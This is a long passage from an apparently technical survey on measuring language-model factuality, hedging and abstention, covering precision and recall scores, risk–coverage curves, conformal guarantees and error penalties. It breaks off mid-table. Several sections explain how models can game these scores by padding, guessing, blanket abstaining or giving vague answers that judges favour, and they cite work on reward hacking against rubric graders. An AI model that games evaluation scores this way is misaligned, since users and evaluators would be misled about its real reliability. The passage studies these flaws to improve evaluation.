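People also disagree about hedges. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), two researchers sorted responses by wording into hedged ("I think"), qualified ("likely") and assertive ("definitely"). Their agreement on 359 responses was 0.498 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then reread their definitions, scored the responses again and reached 1.0. Clear definitions evidently help, but this result doesn't show that new raters would agree as well, because the same two people rescored the same responses.

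Published "hedging rates" can also measure different things. In *The FACTS Leaderboard*, the hedging rate is the share of questions not attempted, which includes every plain "I don't know". In *Jagged Judges* (2026), a response counts as hedged if it includes opposing arguments, expressions of uncertainty or caveats such as "with the exception of". A thorough essay would count as hedged under the second definition, and a flat "I don't know" in reply to a factual question would count as hedged under both.

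### Long answers and the reward for brevity

A biography or a medical explanation can contain dozens of claims, some true and some false, so a single grade is not very informative. FActScore, which Min, Krishna and colleagues introduced in 2023, became a common starting point. It breaks a response into short factual claims, checks each one against a source such as Wikipedia, and calculates the response's precision, which is the share of claims that the source supports.

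A model can raise its precision by leaving things out. A biography of Marie Curie with 34 supported claims and 6 unsupported ones has a precision of 85%, while one that says only that she was a scientist scores 100%. FActScore also excludes abstentions from its average, so a model can improve its score by declining to write about obscure people. Min and colleagues acknowledged that their score doesn't measure recall, the share of relevant facts that a response includes.

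LongFact, a 2024 benchmark, combines precision with recall. Nobody can list every fact that a good answer might contain, so the evaluator chooses K, the number of supported claims a user would want. Recall is the number of supported claims in the response divided by K, up to a maximum of 1. The final score, F1@K, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays low if either is low. With K set to 40, two responses compare as follows:

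| | Short response | Long response |
|---|---|---|
| Claims | 10 | 40 |
| Supported claims | 9 | 34 |
| Precision | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Recall (supported ÷ 40) | 0.225 | 0.85 |
| F1@40 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

The short response has higher precision, but the long one has a much higher F1@40. The size of that lead depends on K. If the user wants only ten facts, the short response scores 0.90 and the long one 0.92, and the long response's six unsupported claims may well be a worse problem than its small lead suggests.

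F1@K can also reward guessing. When a response has fewer than K supported claims, its F1@K equals twice the number of supported claims divided by the sum of K and the total number of claims. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected score whenever the claim's chance of being supported is more than half the current score. For the short response, which scores 0.36, that means any claim with more than an 18% chance. Adding 30 claims, of which 6 are supported and 24 are not, would raise its F1@40 from 0.36 to 0.375 while lowering its precision from 0.90 to 0.375.

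Neither precision nor F1@K is safe to report alone, because precision doesn't measure omissions and F1@K can hide many errors in a response that was too short to begin with.

### Checking that a response says something useful

TruthfulQA, which Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced in 2021, contains 817 questions that tend to elicit popular misconceptions. It counts a response as truthful if it states nothing false, so "I have no comment" counts as truthful. The benchmark therefore also scores informativeness and reports the share of responses that are both truthful and informative. A model that always gave that response would score 100% for truthfulness and zero on the combined measure. The combined measure only helps if developers publish it, and they could still advertise the truthfulness score alone.

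Google's FACTS Grounding, which Jacovi, Wang and colleagues described in 2025, builds the requirement to answer into a single score. The model receives a long document and a request, such as for a summary or an explanation, and must rely only on the document. A model could avoid unsupported claims by copying one harmless sentence. The judges, also language models, therefore first check whether the response addresses the request. If it doesn't, they disqualify it, and it counts as a failure even if every word comes from the document.

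This rule stops the most obvious evasions, but a response needs only to reach the judges' minimum. Among qualifying responses with no unsupported claims, a thin one scores as well as a thorough one. The rule's effect also depends heavily on how strictly the judges apply it. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examined language models that check responses against a list of criteria and sorted their mistakes into types. Two of these types favor vague responses. Some checkers inferred claims from the context and gave credit for them, though the response never stated them. Others accepted a general mention of a category when the criterion required several specific items.

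However, detailed criteria usually push models towards longer answers. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a study of training with detailed criteria in which 90.2% of the weight went to criteria about what a response must contain. Longer responses to the same prompt tended to meet more of these criteria. Training a model this way is more likely to produce padded answers than short, evasive ones.

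### Filters that delete doubtful claims

Some systems remove doubtful claims before the user sees them. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, split a response into claims, estimate confidence in each and delete those below a cutoff. They set the cutoff using examples that people have checked, so that every remaining claim is correct in, say, 90% of responses. This is a statistical guarantee, provided that new questions resemble the checked examples.

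An empty response also satisfies the guarantee, because it contains no false claims. The guarantee covers all the remaining claims together, so the filter may have to delete many claims to meet it. If each claim has a 95% chance of being true and the claims are independent, two claims are both true about 90% of the time, but three are all true only 86% of the time. To keep the 90% guarantee, the filter could leave only two claims. If the biography with 34 supported claims shrank to two true ones, its precision would rise from 85% to 100%, but its F1@40 would fall from 0.85 to about 0.10.

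The filter can keep more claims when its confidence estimates separate true claims from false ones well. They often don't, and filtering can then remove many accurate and valuable claims, as Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) point out in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*. They add that the guarantee holds on average over all topics, so it may fail on particular ones. Anyone who reports a factuality guarantee should also report the share of true claims the filter kept.

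### When judges punish caution

Hedging can lower a score, because many automated judges mark down answers that sound unsure. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) added phrases such as "I'm not sure" to answers that people had already checked, without changing the facts. Judges were given the reference answer and had to decide whether each answer was correct, with no option for "not attempted".

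As a judge, Llama-3-8B accepted 95.0% of correct GPT-4 answers, but only 47.8% when the answers expressed doubt. For the larger Llama-3-70B, the share fell only from 94.8% to 91.8%. Human judges did not show this bias. Llama-3-8B is a small model that was already weak by the standards of 2025, so current graders with careful instructions probably penalise hedges much less. In a separate test where judges chose the better of two responses, adding expressions of doubt to the stronger model's responses shifted more than 30% of the preferences to the weaker model.

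Vague answers, by contrast, can appeal more to automated graders than to people. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote responses to 100 questions, mostly about language technology, so that they made many general claims in place of a few specific ones. They then compared people's preferences with those of language model judges (including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) and reward models. A reward model is a program that scores responses during training to teach another model what people like. On these pairs, the reward models disagreed with the human majority more than half of the time, and both kinds of grader chose the vague version more often than people did. The researchers suggest that vague statements may have attracted fewer penalties in the training data because they are harder to prove false.

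The two findings are consistent because they concern different kinds of hedge. "I'm not sure, but it was 1912" is specific but sounds doubtful, while "exercise supports health and enhances well-being" is vague but sounds confident. The automated judges in these studies tended to undervalue the first kind and overvalue the second, so a developer who trains a model to score well with them may get one that expresses doubt less often and gives vaguer answers.

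Whether caution helps or hurts depends mainly on how the evaluator turns judgements into a score. If the score counts only false claims, or divides correct answers by attempted ones, hedging and abstaining usually improve it, as *The FACTS Leaderboard* notes of its own attempted-accuracy measure. If a judge must mark every short answer right or wrong, expressing doubt can only worsen the score, and does so most when the judge is weak. If judges compare long responses without a reference answer, vague but confident responses have the advantage.

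Evaluators can test their graders for both biases by taking a few hundred answers with known grades, adding "probably" or a disclaimer to each one, and grading them again. The grader is penalizing hedging if correct answers lose credit, and excusing hedged errors if wrong answers become "not attempted". Evaluators can also replace each specific answer with a true but vague one to see whether the grader gives credit for answers that contain almost no information.

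## Comparing systems that answer different shares of the questions

System A answered 900 of the 1,000 questions with a selective accuracy of 80%, and System B answered only 300 with 90%, so the two scores cover different sets of questions. An evaluator can test whether B is better at answering the questions by making both systems answer the same number of them.

### Answering only above a cut-off

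In selective prediction, a system produces an answer to every question and gives each answer a confidence score. The user sees the answer if its score reaches a cut-off. Otherwise the system abstains. With a higher cut-off, the user sees fewer answers and, if correct answers tend to get higher scores, a smaller share of them are wrong.

A language model's confidence score can come from several places. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*, tested four:

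- how probable the model found the words of its own answer
- P(True), the probability the model gives to "true" when asked whether its answer is correct
- how well several answers to the same question agree in meaning
- a probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict from the model's internal activity whether the answer is correct

*On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) uses two numbers to describe a system that can decline to answer: its coverage, which is the share of questions it answers, and its selective risk, which is its error rate on those answers. To draw a risk–coverage curve, the evaluator sorts the answers from most to least confident and works down the list, recalculating both numbers as each answer is added.

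Suppose A and B answer all 1,000 questions and attach a score to each answer. These are four points from each curve.

| Most confident answers kept | Coverage | A: correct | A: selective risk | B: correct | B: selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 30% | 285 | 5% | 270 | 10% |
| 600 | 60% | 525 | 12.5% | 450 | 25% |
| 900 | 90% | 720 | 20% | 570 | 36.7% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 750 | 25% | 600 | 40% |

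A's developer set the confidence cut-off so that A answers 900 questions, and B's developer set it so that B answers 300. Both curves rise with coverage because the less confident answers are wrong more often. If A's confidence scores were unrelated to whether its answers were correct, its selective risk would be about 25% at every coverage.

*SpanUQ* (2026) gives a real example, using a method that scores individual passages ("spans") within a response. Human annotators judged 18.6% of the spans to be false. Removing the 20% that the method was least sure of cut the error rate among the rest to 10.5%, so a developer who could tolerate about 10% errors would keep about 80% of the spans. These figures imply that roughly half of the removed spans were true.

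### Comparing at equal coverage

At 30% coverage, A is right 95% of the time and B 90%, so B's apparent advantage came entirely from answering less. The evaluator can also hold the error rate constant and compare coverage. Wen and colleagues list this measure as Coverage@Acc, the largest coverage at which a system still reaches a given accuracy. At 90% accuracy, A can answer about 450 questions and B only 300.

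Zhang and colleagues explain that a single score can't replace this comparison because any score over all questions must include some value for each abstention. Two systems can therefore get different scores just because one abstains more, even if it abstains at random.

Even at equal coverage, A's lead could come from higher accuracy across all the questions or from better selection of which answers to give. If both systems withheld answers at random, selective risk would be 25% for A and 40% for B. Giving only the 300 most confident answers cuts A's risk by four-fifths, to 5%, and B's by three-quarters, to 10%. B is nearly as good at selecting answers, so most of A's lead comes from its higher accuracy across all the questions.

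Zhang and colleagues separate the two abilities exactly. They start from one model and compare different ways of making it abstain. In a slightly rearranged form, their equation is:

selective risk = (*r* − (1 − *c*) × *d*) ÷ *c* − *g*

Here *r* is the original model's error rate when it answers everything, *c* is coverage, and *d* is the share of withheld answers that would have been wrong. The last term, *g*, is the net number of answers the method corrected, divided by the number of questions answered. B's cut-off changes no answers, so *g* is zero and the equation gives (0.40 − 0.70 × 0.529) ÷ 0.30, or 10%.

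They used this equation to study TruthRL, a method that trains a model with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. Across nine combinations of small open models and factual question sets, 84.3% of the answers that the trained models withheld would have been wrong. For the untrained models, the figure was 59.5% with a cut-off based on word probabilities and 84.6% with one based on agreement between sampled answers. The TruthRL models still had lower risk at the same coverage, because training had also improved their answers. A developer might well have credited the lower risk to better judgement about when to abstain.

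Zhang and colleagues then trained the models for accuracy alone and added a cut-off based on a probe. When this combination answered the same share of questions as TruthRL, its selective risk was 1.5 points lower on average, and it did better in 17 of 27 comparisons. The advantage came from one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B. The combination did slightly worse than TruthRL on the other two models, so the result is stronger evidence that a separate cut-off can compete with TruthRL than that it is better.

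A model trained to abstain usually gives one point rather than a curve, because it has no cut-off to adjust. Retraining TruthRL with three different rewards for abstaining changed its coverage by less than five points in eight of the nine settings. An evaluator can still compare such a model with a system that has a cut-off by adjusting the cut-off until the two have the same coverage.

Matching coverage is unnecessary when one system answers more questions and is also wrong less often. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) trained a separate selector to decide which of Qwen3-14B's answers to show. On trivia questions, it raised coverage from the older filter's 20.2% to 30.9% and cut selective risk, the share of shown answers that are wrong, from 23.0% to 14.5%. Per 100 questions, that is about 26 correct answers instead of 16, with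 no more wrong ones. The selector therefore does better on those questions under any plausible weighting of errors and abstentions.

### Correct answers that abstentions discard

Forced-answer accuracy is the share of all questions a system gets right when it is told never to abstain. Under this rule, A gets 750 questions right and B gets 600. When allowed to abstain, A gets 720 right and B gets 270, so A loses 30 correct answers by abstaining and B loses 330.

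The 700 answers B withholds include 330 correct and 370 wrong ones, so showing all of them would give users more new errors than new correct answers. It might be better to show only the next 300 in order of confidence, of which 180 are correct and 120 are wrong. But if a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a correct one does good, B is right to withhold these too. By the same weighting, A answers too many questions, because its answers ranked 601st to 900th by confidence include 195 correct and 105 wrong.

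Making a system answer every question also helps explain a low score. Moon's 12 small checkpoints all scored below zero under the three-point penalty, and they were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when forced to answer. A low score under the penalty could therefore reflect a lack of knowledge, poor decisions about when to answer, or both.

To measure the decisions separately, Moon compared each model's abstentions with an equal number chosen using P(True). On average, the models discarded about 7 more correct answers per 100 abstentions than P(True) would have. The difference ranged from 29 fewer to 19 more across checkpoints.

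Telling a model never to abstain may change its answer, so the forced answer isn't always the one it withheld by abstaining. Moon tried two ways of dealing with this, and the average changed to about 1 with one and 15 with the other. Forced-answer accuracy is fairly simple to measure, but the number of correct answers lost to abstention is much less certain.

### Where to put the cut-off

C. K. Chow worked out the basic theory of rejection in pattern recognition. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970) describes a rule that rejects a pattern when the probability of its most likely class falls below a threshold. No other rule makes fewer errors for the same number of rejections.

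Chow also showed how to calculate the error rate from the rejections alone. If lowering the threshold from 80% to 79% lets ten more answers through, about two of them will be wrong, so counting answers as the threshold moves gives the number of errors without anyone checking the answers. Both results depend on accurate probabilities. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the probabilities contain errors, and proposes a separate threshold for each class. A language model that is overconfident about medicine but not about sport might similarly need a higher threshold for medicine.

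El-Yaniv and Wiener studied what share of inputs a system can answer if it must never be wrong. A system could meet this requirement by rejecting every input, so the difficulty is guaranteeing that it also answers some. Their method keeps every candidate rule that fits the training examples and answers only where all of those rules agree. If the number of candidate rules is finite and one of them is perfect, the share it is guaranteed to answer approaches 100% as the examples accumulate. But for linear classifiers, which separate two classes with a flat boundary, they found a case in which the system must reject every input to be certain of avoiding errors. A very low error target can therefore leave a system answering almost no questions.

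Developers can use three methods to decide when a system should abstain. They can set a penalty for each abstention and minimise the total penalty from errors and abstentions, cap the selective risk (the error rate on answered questions) and answer as many questions as possible, or require a minimum coverage and make as few errors as possible. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) proved that all three lead to the same kind of strategy, in which the system answers when its chance of error is below some threshold and abstains when it is above. At exactly the threshold, the system may need to choose at random. Finding the threshold requires only a score that ranks questions correctly by risk.

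Suppose that System A's chance of error is constant within each successive batch of answers in the table. System A then gives its 600 most confident answers under any one of three rules: a 12.5% cap on selective risk, a minimum coverage of 60%, or a penalty for each rejection of between 20% and 35% of the penalty for an error.

When the questions get harder, coverage falls under a cap on risk, possibly to zero, and risk rises under a minimum coverage requirement. Under a fixed penalty, the threshold stays the same, and both coverage and risk can change.

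A cap on selective risk also applies only to the average across the answers given, so individual answers can exceed it. Under the 12.5% cap, half of the answers that A gives have a 20% chance of being wrong, and the safer half keep the average within the cap. Adding easy questions to the test would let A give even riskier answers without breaking the cap.

### One number for the whole curve

Researchers often reduce a risk–coverage curve to the area under it, known as AURC. This is the average selective risk over all possible coverages, so lower is better. Franc and colleagues point out that this is the risk a user should expect if someone picks the required coverage at random. If errors are spread evenly within each batch, A's AURC is 0.117 and B's is 0.221.

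AURC gives a lot of weight to the most confident answers. The top answer counts towards the selective risk at every coverage, and at the lowest coverages few other answers dilute it. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (Traub, Bungert and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can give a better AURC to a system that is worse both at answering and at ranking its answers by confidence. The same problem occurs when AURC is used to compare two invented systems with ten answers each.

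| | System C | System D |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers, by confidence rank | 1st and 10th | 4th, 5th and 6th |
| Accuracy | 80% | 70% |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| AUGRC (lower is better) | 0.11 | 0.18 |

AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one. System C has better accuracy and AUROC than System D, but D has the better AURC. C gave its highest confidence score to a wrong answer, which adds 0.29 to its AURC, almost 30 times as much as the wrong answer with its lowest score.

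Traub and colleagues propose the area under the generalised risk–coverage curve, or AUGRC. Generalised risk is the number of wrong answers given divided by all questions, including those the system declined. AUGRC averages it over every coverage, and depends on accuracy and AUROC as follows:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × accuracy × (1 − accuracy) + ½ × (1 − accuracy)²

For very small samples like C and D, averaging over the cut-offs gives a slightly higher value. Improving either accuracy or AUROC while holding the other fixed always improves AUGRC. A scores about 0.076 and B about 0.140, so averaged over all cut-offs, A gives about 76 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and B about 140.

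When Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores for image classifiers on six datasets, replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of them. In one case, AURC gave a better score to the method with lower accuracy and a worse confidence ranking, because of a few confident errors among 446. The images behind those errors were ambiguous or wrongly labelled. Language model benchmarks also contain faulty reference answers, so a model could have a poor AURC partly because it confidently gave correct answers that were marked wrong.

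Still, extra weight on confident errors is sometimes justified. If a firm showed users only each system's single most confident answer, System C's would be wrong and System D's would be right. AUGRC is the better default for comparing methods, but a firm that knows roughly what coverage it needs should look at the part of the curve around that level.

Neither area depends on how high the confidence scores are. *BAS* (Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues, 2026) points out that AURC depends only on the order of the scores. A model whose scores run from 98% to 99% can have the same AURC as one whose scores run from 10% to 90%, but with a cut-off of 95%, the first would answer every question and the second would answer none.

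Other summary measures are meant to remove the effect of accuracy. Excess AURC subtracts the area that a perfect ranking of the same answers would have, but Traub and colleagues note that the result still depends on accuracy. The prediction rejection ratio, one of many measures used in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026), shows how far the curve lies from random rejection towards a perfect ranking. The *SpanUQ* method covered 58.7% of that distance. These measures can help someone choose a confidence score for a particular model, but a model with very low accuracy can still score well on them.

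The area under a risk-coverage curve (AURC) also depends on where the curve stops. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) tried to reproduce a published AURC and found that the original hadn't stated the coverage range. For a system that is right 63% of the time, a perfect ranking gives an AURC of about 0.08 over the whole curve but about 0.01 if the curve stops at 73.7% coverage. Two AURC values are comparable only if they cover the same range, and even then a system with a higher overall error rate will tend to have a higher AURC.

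None of these summaries shows the cut-off that the developer chose. A has the better AURC and AUGRC, and its AUROC is slightly higher, at 0.76 against 0.75. Yet as deployed, A gives 180 wrong answers per 1,000 questions and B gives 30. These summaries include A's performance at other cut-offs, which is little help to a customer who can't change the setting. The selective risk at the deployed cut-off, however, can't show whether another setting would be better.

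Even the curve can make a system look more reliable than it is, because an evaluator who uses it to choose a cut-off has already seen the test results. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) therefore also reports target calibration error, the average gap between the risk a developer aims for and the risk on the test set. The target risk is harder to meet on new kinds of question. When Terven and colleagues applied their trivia selector to another question set without recalibrating it, it scored worse than always abstaining would have.

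### Conformal prediction

"Coverage" has a different meaning in conformal prediction, a method that gives several possible answers with a statistical guarantee. There it refers to the guarantee, which *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) defines as the probability that a set of answers contains the true one.

To get 90% coverage, a developer takes questions with known answers and scores how badly each true answer fits the model's predictions, for example by how little probability the model gave it. The developer then finds the score that about 90% of the true answers fall below. For a new question, the system lists every possible answer that scores below that limit. If new questions resemble the old ones, the list will contain the true answer at least 90% of the time.

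A system that always lists every possible answer has 100% coverage but is useless. Real systems can come close to this. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) aimed for 90% coverage in predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word. The standard method achieved 91.2%, but its sets contained 847 tokens on average. The paper calls these sets uninformative, even though they meet the coverage guarantee. Anyone who reports conformal coverage should also report set size.

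The average set size isn't enough if the system treats small sets as answers and large ones as abstentions. Suppose it lists every option for 500 questions and gives a single answer for the other 500, of which 400 are correct. Coverage is 90%, because the correct answer is in the set for 900 of the 1,000 questions, but the single answers are right only 80% of the time. Size-stratified coverage, another of the measures in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, would show this gap because it calculates coverage separately for each set size.

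Open-ended questions have no complete list of possible answers, so a language model usually has to build its answer set from answers it has generated. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models* (2026) explains that this limits how often the set can be guaranteed to contain the correct answer. If the correct answer appears among the model's candidates for only 70% of the calibration questions, no selection from those candidates can include it for 90% of them.

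Researchers have also applied conformal methods directly to abstention, but the guarantees differ. Some earlier work limits the probability that a system both answers a question and gets it wrong. B would meet a 3% limit, although one in ten of its answers is wrong, and so would a system that answered only 3% of questions and got them all wrong. *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention* and *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) instead aim to control the error rate among the answers given, which is what most users would take an "error guarantee" to mean. A system can still meet that guarantee by answering very few questions, so its coverage needs to be reported too.

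### Carrying out the comparison

An evaluator comparing two systems should collect an answer and a confidence score for every question, then publish the full risk–coverage curves with each developer's cut-off marked. If a system abstains on its own and provides no confidence scores, the evaluator should still plot its single point. The evaluator can also report a summary such as AUGRC beside the curves, stating the range of coverage it includes.

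The evaluator can then compare selective risk at the coverage of the more cautious system. With 300 answers each, A makes 15 errors and B makes 30. If the systems were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large only about one time in fifty. On a test a tenth of the size, the gap would be one or two answers, which would be very little evidence that A is better. If their risk-coverage curves cross, neither system is better at every coverage, and the choice depends on how many questions the user needs answered.

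Measuring forced-answer accuracy requires a second run with instructions not to abstain. The evaluator should count any remaining abstentions as failures and keep the answers, because they show what each system withheld in the first run.

Two systems with identical curves can decline very different questions, so evaluators should also read what each system declined. If most of B's 330 discarded correct answers were about medicine, B would be a poor choice for a clinic, whatever its overall coverage.

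The declined questions can also show whether a model abstains for good reasons. In *PhantomBench*, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Qwen 3 8B abstained most often on things that don't exist. They also tended to abstain more often on things that do exist, so some of their success probably came from abstaining more in general. Abstention can also affect some groups of users more than others. Wen and colleagues cite a study in which training a model to avoid toxic language also made it avoid responding in African American English more than in White American English. Sorting the declined questions by dialect would reveal this difference, which an overall coverage figure would not show.

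## Setting a price for wrong answers and for no answer

A risk–coverage curve shows how many mistakes a model makes at each level of coverage, but users still have to decide how many they will accept in exchange for more answers. An evaluator can build that decision into the score by penalizing wrong answers and, if necessary, setting a separate penalty for no answer.

### When answering pays

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses L points. If a system has a probability *p* of being right, answering earns it *p* − L × (1 − *p*) points on average. That beats the zero for abstaining whenever *p* is above the threshold

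t = L ÷ (1 + L)

With no penalty for a wrong answer, t is zero, so any chance of being right makes a guess worthwhile. A penalty of 1 point raises t to 50%, 3 points raises it to 75%, and 9 points raises it to 90%.

The same rule appears in other forms. Kalai and colleagues give 1 point for a correct answer, t for an abstention and 0 for an error. They find this version easier to understand. If abstaining earns 75% credit, answering raises the expected score only when the system is more than 75% sure. Terven and colleagues give 1 − t, 0 and −t for the same three outcomes. Subtracting t from each of Kalai's scores gives Terven's, and dividing those by 1 − t gives 1, 0 and −L. All three versions therefore reward the same behaviour and rank systems in the same order.

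In Terven and colleagues' version, a system's average gain per question over one that always abstains is

gain = coverage × (selective accuracy − t)

and multiplying this by 1 + L converts it to points in the first version. The table gives the total points for Systems A and B on their 1,000 questions.

| L | t | System A | System B | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 720 | 270 | 0 |
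| 1 | 50% | 540 | 240 | 0 |
| 3 | 75% | 180 | 180 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| 9 | 90% | −900 | 0 | 0 |

A scores higher when L is below 3, the two tie at 180 points when L is 3, and B scores higher above that. The tie comes at 3 because A gives three extra correct answers for each extra wrong one. Whether B ranks as the more reliable system therefore depends on the penalty, and either developer could choose one that favors its own product. For this reason, *The Missing "I Don't Know"* recommends publishing scores across a range of thresholds. It shows that any set of points for correct answers, abstentions and errors reduces to a single threshold, t, provided that a correct answer earns more than an abstention and an abstention earns at least as much as an error. A range of t from 0 to just under 1 therefore covers every such set.

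B's win at high penalties also depends on A's developer leaving the cut-off unchanged. If A gave only its 300 most confident answers, of which 285 are correct, it would score 150 points at L = 9 instead of losing 900, and B would still score zero. The table compares the products as their developers configured them, so it doesn't show which has the better underlying model.

When every system scores below zero, the ranking mostly shows which models answered least, because giving more answers of the same quality lowers the score when selective accuracy is below t. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* applies two penalties for wrong answers to eight models' 2024 SimpleQA results. OpenAI's o1-preview ranked first at L = 1. At L = 2, it fell to fifth and Claude 3 Sonnet ranked first, although Claude 3 Sonnet got only 23% of its attempted questions right and o1-preview got 47%. Always abstaining would have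 beaten all eight models at both penalties.

### Charging for an abstention

An evaluator who thinks that abstaining should cost something can deduct *a* points for it. Answering then pays when *p* − L × (1 − *p*) is greater than −*a*, which lowers the threshold to

t = (L − *a*) ÷ (1 + L)

With L = 3 and *a* = 1, the threshold is 50% instead of 75%. A scores 720 − 540 − 100 = 80, B scores 270 − 90 − 700 = −520, and a system that never answers scores −1,000. Adding one point per question and halving the totals gives 540, 240 and 0, the same scores as for L = 1 with no penalty for abstaining. In general, adding *a* to each question's score and dividing by 1 + *a* turns the scheme into one with no abstention penalty and an error penalty of (L − *a*) ÷ (1 + *a*). On a single set of questions, then, penalizing abstention only lowers t and moves the zero point, which is why B's score is negative.

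The charge for abstaining is useful when the harm from no answer differs between kinds of question. Suppose a hospital's staff use a chatbot by day, when a pharmacist is down the corridor, and at night, when nobody is. The evaluator could set L at 3 for both and charge 1 point for an abstention at night. The system should then answer at night when it is more than 50% sure, but by day only when it is more than 75% sure. Using L = 1 and no charge at night would give the same 50% threshold, but the night questions would count for only half as much in the total. With both L and *a*, the evaluator can set the threshold and the weight of each kind of question.

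### Working out the price from a user's costs

If someone can estimate how each outcome affects the user, the penalties for wrong answers and abstentions can be based on that estimate. Suppose a programmer asks a chatbot for the name of a software setting. Reading a correct answer takes 1 minute. If the chatbot abstains, the programmer spends another 10 minutes looking up the setting, for a total of 11. A wrong answer takes 61 minutes, 1 to read it and 60 to discover what went wrong.

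Answering saves time on average when 1 × *p* + 61 × (1 − *p*) is less than 11, so *p* must be above 50/60, or 0.83. The same result comes from a general formula for the penalty:

L = (cost of a wrong answer − cost of no answer) ÷ (cost of no answer − cost of a correct answer)

Here L is 50 ÷ 10, or 5. If the documentation is poor and looking up the setting takes 40 minutes, an unanswered question takes 41 minutes in total. L then falls to 20 ÷ 40, or 0.5, and t falls to 0.33. The table shows the total minutes that 1,000 such questions would take.

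| | System A | System B | Never answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answer costs 11 minutes | 12,800 | 9,800 | 11,000 |
| No answer costs 41 minutes | 15,800 | 30,800 | 41,000 |

With good documentation, B saves the programmer 20 hours compared with a chatbot that never answers, while A adds 30. With poor documentation, the programmer needs about half as much time with A as with B. Each system gave the same answers in both cases and each wrong answer wasted the same amount of time, so the only difference was what the programmer could do without an answer.

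People who check every answer can use a system that answers much more often when unsure than people who trust what they read can. Suppose the programmer checks every answer, which takes 5 minutes, and looks up the setting in the good documentation if the answer is wrong. A correct answer now takes 6 minutes, a wrong one 16 and no answer 11, so L is 1 and t is 50%.

Estimates like these are rough, and one price rarely suits a whole benchmark. Kalai and colleagues point out that overstating a lift's capacity limit does more harm than inventing a meaning for an acronym or making a small mistake while helping a student to study. They also note that OpenAI's published guidelines for its models only rank the outcomes, with a correct answer better than none and none better than a wrong one. That ranking places t between 0 and 1, which is almost no help in choosing between A and B. Kalai and colleagues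 propose stating the price in the question.

### The F-score

Many evaluators avoid choosing a price by using a formula that combines accuracy with selective accuracy. The formula still contains a price, but one that is harder to see. Wei and colleagues suggest an F-score for SimpleQA, the harmonic mean of the two measures, which simplifies to

F = 2 × correct ÷ (all questions + attempted questions)

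The measure has the advantage of giving zero to a system that always abstains. But answering one more question adds 1 to the bottom of the fraction and, with probability *p*, adds 2 to the top, so it raises the score on average whenever *p* is more than half the current score.

Under this measure, a system can gain by guessing even when it is less than 50% sure, the threshold above which Wei and colleagues warn that it should always guess. The true threshold is lowest for the weakest systems. GPT-4o, with an F-score of 38.4%, would have gained from any guess with more than a 19% chance of being right. For GPT-4o-mini, which scored 8.6%, a 5% chance would have been enough. Because F can't exceed 1, it never penalises an error by more than it rewards a correct answer, so it can't represent a user like the programmer with good documentation.

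System B's F-score is 0.42, against 0.76 for A. If B also answered the 600 questions it was next most confident about and got half of them wrong, its score would rise to 0.60. Wei and colleagues give a similar example. A model that answers everything and gets 30% right has an F-score of 30%, the same as a model that gets 19% of all questions right with a selective accuracy of 80%. The first gives 70 wrong answers per 100 questions, and the second gives about 5.

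They describe a fixed penalty as the alternative that avoids this loophole, though it requires a "somewhat arbitrary" choice of threshold. That seems a fair trade-off, since readers can at least see a stated threshold and disagree with it.

### Reliability scores in training research

Researchers who train models to abstain have proposed other combined measures. Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *KARL*, judge their training method partly by a score called Rely, taken from earlier work:

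Rely = (1 − abstained) × (1 − wrong) + abstained × correct

Each term is a share of all questions. Because the three shares add up to 1, the formula simplifies to

Rely = correct + abstained × (1 − abstained)

The second term is a bonus that depends only on how often the system abstains, not on which questions it declines. It is largest, at 0.25, when the system abstains half the time. A system that is right 40% of the time and answers everything scores 0.40. If it abstained on 30% of the questions at random, it would score 0.28 + 0.21 = 0.49.

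The threshold for answering also changes as the system abstains more, since answering raises the score only when *p* is above 1 − 2 × abstained. A system that answers everything can raise its score by withholding any answer that is less than certain to be correct. Once it abstains on more than half of the questions, the threshold is below zero, and even an answer that is sure to be wrong raises the score. An and Xu (2025) found the same fault in a different way in *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward*. On a test of only unanswerable questions, a model that always abstains gets a Rely-type score of 0, and one that gives false answers to half of them gets 0.25.

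A method can be good even if the measure used to evaluate it is flawed. The table shows points per 100 questions for three versions of Llama-3.1-8B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries. Gao and colleagues trained the first with rewards only for correct answers, and the second with TruthRL's reward of 1, 0 or −1.

| | Correct | Wrong | Rely | L = 1 | L = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
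| Accuracy reward | 56.3 | 43.7 | 56.3 | 12.6 | −74.8 |
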